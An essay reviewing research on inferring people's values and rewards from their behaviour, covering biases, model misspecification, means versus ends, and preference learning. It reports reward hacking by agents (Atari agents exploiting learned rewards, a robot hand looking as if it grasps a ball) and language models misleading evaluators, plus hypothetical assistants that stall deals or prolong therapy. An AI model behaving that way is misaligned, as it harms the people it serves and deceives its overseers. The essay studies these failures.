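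In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans apply the same idea to procrastination. A woman has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishing early has a slight advantage. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, but she leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a model based on noisy rationality assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it. An assistant relying on that model might delete the paper from her to-do list at this point. When she finally writes it, the model's estimate returns almost to its starting point, because it can fit her behaviour over the nine days only if her choices are very noisy. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

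### Learning mistakes from data

A researcher who writes a bias into the model by hand may pick the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. An observer who assumed that he was discounting the future might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night. A machine trying to help him could then delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

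Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn from data how a person plans. They assumed that she plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that her rewards are known for some tasks, so the system could use those tasks to infer what mistakes she makes. The second was that she plans almost perfectly, so the system, given none of her rewards, started with a model of a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it to fit her behaviour.

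They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small mazes with rewards in some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the 12 kinds also had some randomness in their choices. The table shows how much of the available reward a system collected when it acted on what it had inferred.

| How the system modelled people | People who planned perfectly | Perfect planners with noisy choices | Average over all 12 kinds |
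|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near perfect | 88.5% | 91.3% | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning people's planning mistakes worked better on average than assuming either perfect planning or noisy rationality, but this depended heavily on the added assumption. Without it (last row), the system could not distinguish people who wanted the rewards from people who were trying to avoid them but planning badly, and it collected almost no reward.

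The learned planners were also imprecise because, as neural networks, they only approximated planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation for the people who planned perfectly, the share rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the lost precision outweighed the benefit of flexibility, and that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

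Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this loss by training a network to estimate the reward function directly from new behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, this method recovered nearly all the available reward for every kind of simulated person.

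They also tried it on a simulated robot arm, which scored 1 if it brought an object to its goal and 0 if the object got no closer. In one test, the system was given only gestures, in which an arm reached towards the goal without picking up the object. A new arm trained on the rewards the system inferred scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures, or assumed they were good attempts at the task, scored zero or less.

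The system could learn even from demonstrations that consistently pointed to the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal, because the known rewards showed that the demonstrator always reached the opposite way. Similarly, an observer who already knew what a few workers wanted could tell whether people want or dread bonuses.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, their method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. The method can't distinguish between goals that produce identical behaviour, and it needed a lot of data for harder tasks. When demonstrations of picking up and placing an object were noisy and badly aimed, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled situations for each, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations. When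 the labels left out some situations, the inferred rewards there were sometimes too high, and the new arm learned to exploit the error.

Such labels are much harder to get for real people. The researchers knew the rewards because they had programmed them, but nobody can look up what a woman wanted when she chose her job. An experimenter could pay her to reach a particular square in a maze and then know fairly well what she wanted. But a system trained on her behaviour in the maze would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a job. Shah and colleagues call even their milder version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different rules of thumb for different tasks.

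### When mistakes are informative

An observer can learn more about how strongly a person prefers one option to another if that person sometimes picks the worse one. A perfectly rational person who always eats at canteen A might prefer it to canteen B by a cent or by a hundred dollars. If a man who prefers A eats at B one day in ten, the rate at which he picks the worse option shows roughly how much worse he thinks it is.

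Chan and colleagues tested how irrationality affects inference using simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the answer. They altered one part of the planning calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer who knew exactly how each simulated person planned then inferred what that person wanted. For seven of the eight kinds, the observer learned more at some degree of irrationality than from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a model of how people weigh gains and losses.

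In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer began with four equally likely theories of what the driver wanted. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever he wanted, so the observer learned almost nothing and still gave the true theory a probability of about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the observer gave the true theory about 50% on average (the geometric mean, calculated from the reported scores).

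These results suggest that human error is less of an obstacle than it first seems, but they depend on the observer modelling the errors correctly. When the observer wrongly assumed that irrational people were noisily rational, she often did worse than if she had ignored their behaviour and kept her initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because he hasn't noticed a larger one farther off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much to him as the large one.

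The observer often did better with an approximate model of a person's errors than by assuming the errors were random. This was usually true when she knew the kind of error but misjudged its strength, and also when she recognised that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. But each simulated person made only one kind of error, and Chan and colleagues note that real people make a mixture, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

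### When the model of the person is wrong

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer can misspecify what a person is able to do, what she knows, or what she is working towards, as well as her biases. If a woman can't drive but the observer thinks she can, her long bus journeys will look like a love of buses. If she walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes she knew will think she wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting his password might appear to enjoy resetting it.

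Long-term plans are especially easy to miss because most records of behaviour are short or incomplete. A website may record that a student reads course notes every night, but not that she later passes an exam and gets a job. It can also be difficult to decide what counts as an action. If a pilot reflexively hits an attacker, the observer must decide whether the blow is evidence of his values. Software that labels actions in videos would make that decision in advance, and the learning system couldn't correct a wrong label because it never observes the pilot's thoughts.

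The output of these methods doesn't reveal such errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of how someone decides still yields a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily that person's own. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that an incorrect model almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. This may matter little if the inferred function still leads to the right actions. But even with unlimited data, assuming noisy rationality guarantees this only if the person takes the best action more often than any other, which the woman who usually gives in to the doughnut shop doesn't do.

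Schwarzer and colleagues report that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in 2023 that an arbitrarily small error in the model of people's behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. The result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel.

Something similar could happen in a simpler case with two options. Suppose a driver sneezes and drifts towards oncoming traffic on one trip in 1,000. She also prefers tea to coffee, but orders coffee one time in 1,000. In both cases the log-odds are about 6.9, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she prefers staying in her lane to drifting exactly as strongly as she prefers tea to coffee. Overlooking a reflex that affects only 0.1% of trips makes the observer badly underestimate how much the driver wants to stay alive.

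Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's result shows what can happen, but not how often. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where small errors do limited damage. If a person behaves exactly as someone with slightly different values would, a system that learns from her will serve her true values about as well as she does. This guarantee doesn't cover the driver who sneezes, because only someone with very different values would deliberately drift into traffic that often.

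### People who are teaching or judging

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may try to teach it instead of just pursuing her own goals, and the same action can then support a different conclusion. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and it sees a woman take the pavement. Someone who wasn't teaching would take either route with equal probability if walking on the grass were allowed, so the robot should be two-thirds sure that it is forbidden. If the robot assumes she is teaching, it should be certain that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed.

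*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used an earlier experiment with 60 people to examine which assumption is safer. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points scored by a learner who would watch them, and they often looped over safe tiles to show that these were safe.

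One program inferred rewards from people's actions by assuming they were trying to teach, while another took their actions at face value. Predictably, the first was less accurate when people weren't teaching. But it was no more accurate than the second even when they were, although its model of teachers came from cognitive science and predicted their behaviour fairly well.

The program failed partly because only 70% of the participants in the teaching group behaved more like the model of a teacher than like someone simply collecting points. In simulations, this mixture reduced the program's accuracy to 90%, which wasn't enough to explain the whole failure. Milli and Dragan suspect that real teachers also differed from the model in ways nobody had identified, and that drawing strong conclusions from each action made the program more sensitive to those differences.

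People can give misleading ratings of a machine's behaviour even when they are not mistaken about what they want. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. In later experiments they cite, language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

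Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, an evaluator values certain features of an outcome, and her rating is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present. Suppose she values the hand being near the ball at *n* and the hand having grasped the ball at *g*. She sees the misleading video, believes both features are present, and gives it 10, so *n* + *g* = 10. This doesn't settle how much she values each one. She then sees a video from the side, which clearly shows the hand near the ball but not holding it, and gives it 0. Now *n* = 0 and *g* = 10, and the system can work out that the behaviour in the first video was worth nothing to her.

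Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees vary enough to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains. But someone must know what she believes and which features she cares about. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might approximate this well enough, since they already represent many human concepts, but they haven't tested this. They also assume that her rating accurately expresses her values given her beliefs, so their model corrects for false beliefs but not for temptation or habit.

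### Predicting choices and identifying values

Nobody can check an inferred reward function directly, and the model that best predicts what people do may be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but if it makes a few small errors about how she plans, it will score worse than the model that is completely wrong about what she values.

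They consider the objection that the details of her work would show what it was for. This is often true, since people who read for pleasure don't usually do practice exams. But they point out that simple models have sometimes predicted better than models of the underlying mechanism. For years, programs that predicted each word from the previous few words outperformed programs that represented the grammar of a sentence.

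Shah and colleagues' results are a clear example of this. The version that began without a nearly perfect planner was the best at predicting what simulated people would do in new mazes. It predicted 72% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the version that began with one. But it recovered only 2.6% of the reward.

Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse at identifying what people want. Their example amounts to this. Of three people who like tea, two buy tea and one buys water. Of six people who like coffee, four buy coffee and two buy water. One model correctly predicts that a third of coffee lovers buy water, and another wrongly predicts that two-thirds do. An observer using either model assumes that tea lovers and coffee lovers are equally common. When she sees someone buy water, she concludes from the accurate model that the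 person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. From the inaccurate model, she concludes that there is a two-thirds chance the person likes coffee, which is correct for this group because two of the three water buyers like coffee.

The inaccurate model does better only because its error cancels the observer's mistake about how common coffee lovers are. If she knew there were twice as many of them, the accurate model would also give two-thirds. But an observer who is learning people's values can't look up how common each value is, so she could easily make this kind of mistake. Improving one part of her model might then make her conclusions worse.

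Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on the results of psychology experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, the data covered more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than every specialised model built for a single task. Its creators first described it as a unified model of human cognition, but softened the claim on publication.

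The critics doubt that Centaur explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether Centaur's success reflects human thinking or patterns specific to the experiments it was trained on. A model that relies on such patterns could be a poor guide to people's values when they face choices unlike those in the experiments.

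Even if the critics are wrong, Centaur doesn't solve Christiano's problem. It covers only a small part of the table he imagined, which lists what people would do but doesn't mark their mistakes. It could help researchers who model those mistakes, since a theory of human error that predicts behaviour much less accurately than Centaur probably leaves out something systematic. But a theory that predicts equally well could still be wrong about what people want. A perfect version of Centaur would predict the wrong answers the students in Nairobi gave, but someone would still have to identify them as mistakes.

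## Which of the goals that people pursue are their values?

The students in Nairobi presumably wanted the 13,000 shillings for what the money could buy. A goal is instrumental if someone wants it as a means to something else, and terminal if she wants it for its own sake. Money is nearly always instrumental, while status could be either. A system that has correctly identified someone's goal still has to find out which kind it is.

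*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she loves ice cream but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) points out that means and ends are easy to distinguish in chess. A player protects her queen only because this helps her win, so a correct reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. The reward function is harder to write down in most of life.

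### Rewarding the means

Marklund and colleagues show that a small confusion between means and ends can have very bad results. Their mathematical example can be told as a story about an illustrator whose AI assistant deals with her clients. On an ordinary day nothing happens, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that a client will want to negotiate the next day. A day of negotiating is worth −1 to her, because she hates it. The assistant can then close the deal, which is worth 100 to her, or drag out the negotiations for another day. After a deal, she goes back to waiting.

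If the assistant always closes deals, each one takes an average of 50 days of waiting, a day of negotiating and a day for the deal. The illustrator gains 99 every 52 days, or about 1.90 a day. Suppose the assistant has learned the right reward for everything except negotiating, which it scores at 5 instead of −1. By its own scoring, closing deals earns 105 every 52 days, or about 2.02 a day, while endless negotiation earns 5 a day. So it never closes a deal, and the illustrator loses 1 every day, which is the worst possible result.

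The assistant could easily make this mistake, because the illustrator probably drops everything when a client calls. Negotiating is unpleasant in itself, but it puts her one step from a deal. Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion with the formula

*c* r̂(*s*) + *k* = (1 − *β*)*r*(*s*) + *βV*\*(*s*)

Here *r* is the true reward function, r̂ is the learned one, and *V*\*(*s*) is how good it is to be in state *s*, counting everything likely to follow. The degree of confusion, *β*, is greater than 0 and at most 1, while *c* and *k* only change the scale. In the story, negotiating has a true reward of −1, but its *V*\* is about 95 higher than that of an ordinary day. A *β* of a little over 3% is enough to make the assistant negotiate for ever.

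Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities for it are rare enough. For a *β* of 10%, their proof guarantees the failure when the deal is worth more than 900 and the daily chance of a client is below 1 in 30, but it can also happen with less extreme numbers.

They think a real environment is vulnerable when it meets two conditions. The most rewarding states cannot be visited often, and there is a valuable intermediate state that is easy to stay in but whose own reward is well below average. If clients turned up every other day on average, each deal would take only four days. The assistant with the wrong reward function would then score about 26 a day by closing deals and 5 by stalling. It would therefore close them, and its error would do no harm.

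### How the confusion gets in

People's choices mix means and ends. In one common training method, people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the developers assume people pick the clip with the higher total reward. But someone watching a clip will probably also consider what the behaviour will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the system learns *V*\* instead of *r*. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

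Something like this seems to have happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues used learned reward functions to train agents to play Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding, and kept collecting learned reward without catching him.

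The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues accept that learned reward functions are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. They also give a more everyday hypothetical case. A therapist may ask a patient who washes his hands compulsively to resist for one minute, then for longer each time. An AI therapist that had learned to value short periods of resistance might keep asking for one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming.

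Rewarding progress doesn't always cause trouble, though. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best, using the same principle as the café deposit. The assistant would gain 5 when negotiations began and lose 5 when they ended, so it would gain nothing by prolonging them. But the designer must already know which rewards are for progress. For rewards learned from people, Van Roy describes a method that estimates *r* and *V*\* separately by assuming that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the prospects at its end. Marklund and colleagues suspect that a perfect separation may be too difficult, and the illustrator example shows that a nearly perfect one may not be enough.

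### Choices that people take back

Separating means from ends would not be enough to identify people's values, because people may not endorse all their terminal goals. A smoker who wishes he had never started may still enjoy cigarettes for their own sake, so smoking could be one of his terminal goals. One way to find out what people endorse is to show them their choices and ask whether they want to change them.

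In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explained six rules for choosing between lotteries to 110 people, most of them students. Under one rule, if you would pick the black lottery from black, grey and white, you should also pick it when only black and grey are on offer. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made a series of choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and what they had chosen, and could change either, both or neither.

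On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule, and only about 10% accepted the opposite rules. But accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

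Later work has made this conclusion less secure. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. People corrected violations of a sensible rule clearly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules. These were transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and the rule about the black lottery. They then tested the black lottery rule on 451 people online. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference is clear, but 51% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules or paid much attention.

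Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got nearly the reverse of the original result. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence in the original study might have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and let people reconsider all their choices, not just those that broke a rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and in the end didn't endorse it.

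Herweg and colleagues also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, lottery A pays nothing with probability 38%, €9 with probability 42% and €30 with probability 20%. Lottery B is slightly worse, because it pays nothing 42% of the time and €9 only 38% of the time. But the same random number decides both lotteries, and for a fifth of the numbers B pays €30 while A pays nothing. Someone who would hate to miss the €30 in that way might knowingly choose B. (The rule that forbids this choice was the one exception to the general pattern, as intentional violations of it were not significantly more common than mistakes.)

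So asking people to reconsider can reveal mistakes that their first choices can't, but how many it reveals depends on the rules, the lotteries and how researchers present them. Researchers also have to interpret the revised choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a revised choice as closer to what people want because they have more information when they make it. This is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs.

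### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies use behavioural data on a huge scale to infer what people want. Their systems usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The engagement ranking showed users more tweets that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side.

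Users also didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, there was less angry, partisan and hostile content. But this ranking might reinforce echo chambers, perhaps because users ask to see less of people they disagree with.

Survey answers can misrepresent what people want. A man may say that he wants long articles about trade policy because it sounds better than admitting he wants gossip, and saying so takes no effort, whereas reading takes time. A defender of engagement ranking could argue that clicks are therefore more reliable evidence of what people want. That is a fair objection to trusting every answer, but it explains less well why people would keep opening posts that make them feel worse, since someone can look at a car crash without wanting to see more crashes.

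A later experiment is some evidence that platforms can show less of this content without reducing people's enjoyment. Northwestern University (2026) describes a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more to constructive discussion. Researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one, analysing about 20 million posts over two months and surveying participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much as before. The researchers asked people about their enjoyment instead of inferring it from clicks, although enjoyment isn't the same as endorsement either.

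### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Welfare economists face the same problem when they advise governments, because they can't recommend whatever people choose if some of those choices are mistakes. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people passively accept a default, face a complicated choice, have little experience, are the target of marketing, or must weigh the present against the future.

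They also suggest ways to recover normative preferences, such as looking at what people choose once they have experience, or requiring them to choose actively. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a company that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to take the initiative to sign up. Many of those who hadn't signed up had therefore probably just not got round to it, and it would have been wrong to infer that they preferred to spend the money now.

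B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to assume less about what lies behind people's choices. They separate the options from the conditions in which people choose, such as the order in which a cafeteria displays its food. One option is unambiguously better than another for someone if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions. A customer who takes whichever is at the front of the counter, fruit or cake, has no unambiguous preference between them. An economist may then discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. For example, an American in London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car has not shown that he wants to be hit.

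Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object to the idea that economists can recover people's true preferences by removing mistakes from their choices. They think this idea assumes an inner rational agent with settled preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They ask readers to imagine a customer who reasons perfectly but has ordinary human feelings about food. If cake attracts her more when it is at the front of the display, she hasn't made an error of logic. She also can't work out by reasoning how attractive cake is apart from how it is displayed, so there may be no fact about which food she really prefers.

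This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it suggests there may be no reward function to identify. It is closer to Charlie Steiner's argument about the thermostat.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. A diner with a nut allergy who orders a nut salad because she misread the menu has made a mistake, even if she has no settled ranking of every dish. This seems right, and it covers many of the cases that matter most. Much of the criticism also doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because it can leave the choice between cake and fruit unsettled. But somebody still has to decide which of them to put at the front of the counter, and the customer may have no preference that determines the answer.

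### Values that behaviour rarely shows

Even a person with settled preferences displays only a few of them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He calls predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. This problem becomes more serious as AI systems grow more powerful, because they can bring about more situations that nobody has faced.

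He thinks that people solve this problem by inferring values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because a scorpion would threaten his health. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*ᵢ)

The first term is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. The second adds up the difference she expects *o* to make to other outcomes she cares about. Suppose Miriam puts the value of having flu at −100 and of not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss is 15 without the vaccine and 5 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 10 to her even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she thought she was immune to flu, it would be worth nothing to her.

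An observer can also infer from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, which makes de Font-Reaulx's proposal relevant to the problem of means and ends. A system that stored only a number for each outcome would record that she values being vaccinated but not why, and might book her a second, useless injection.

The method depends on finding the right reason, though. Miriam may get the vaccine to protect her grandmother or because her employer requires it, and each reason leads to different predictions about what else she wants. The scorpion is an easy case because a sting would hinder almost any goal a person could have. Inferring some of a person's values from others is least reliable when their goals conflict, since the observer then needs to know how much each goal matters to them.

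De Font-Reaulx himself asks how to treat values that rest on false beliefs. A man may value smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. An AI could help him get what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts, and the formula doesn't specify which.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton doubt that preferences are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by values such as fairness or loyalty. Such a ranking also requires people to be able to compare everything, but someone choosing between two very different careers may neither prefer one overall nor be indifferent. They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected could agree on. A tutor, for example, shouldn't hand over the answers just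 because a pupil would like that.

But people have to agree on those standards, and what they would agree to depends on what they want. The standard for a personal assistant would presumably also require it to help its user get what she wants, so it would still have to infer what she wants. The proposal could reduce the harm from a wrong inference, because a good standard would rule out some actions regardless of what the system believed about its user.

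### Learning what one wants

People often say that they thought they wanted something, got it and were disappointed. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take this as evidence that people don't fully know their own values, but form beliefs about them as they do about anything else. On their account, people use feelings of reward as evidence for these beliefs. For example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. She then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, she decides that the disgust is probably an automatic reaction to insects and weak evidence of what she values, so she partly ignores it.

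De Font-Reaulx has since defended a similar view in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). He compares reward signals to the retinal signals that help people judge distance, since both are evidence about something other than themselves. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though it would taste the same. He now thinks that nothing is simply a terminal or an instrumental goal, because all motivation aims at a single quantity, basic value, that the mind can only estimate. He accepts that these estimates can stay wrong permanently. If basic value for someone lay in healthy eating but her reward signals responded to sugar, learning from those signals alone would never correct her estimates.

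If people are still learning their values, even choices they fully endorse may not show what those values are. But there may be nothing definite for them to learn. One of Wentworth and Lorell's readers described someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that the illness distorts her feelings, or that she only values singing when she is well, and it seems that no evidence could settle which is true. Another reader thought that a teenager who gives up an ideal has changed his values rather than discovered his real ones.

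Wentworth and Lorell say only that people reason as though they had real values to discover. Wentworth adds that an idea can be useful even when no evidence could settle it completely. In a standard model of a gas, for example, someone who had measured every particle's speed would still be very slightly unsure of the temperature. This is a good reply when the remaining uncertainty is small, but it helps less with a person who can't decide whether she would want to spend her life in a machine that gave her perfect but false experiences. A system acting on her values would have to either connect her or not.
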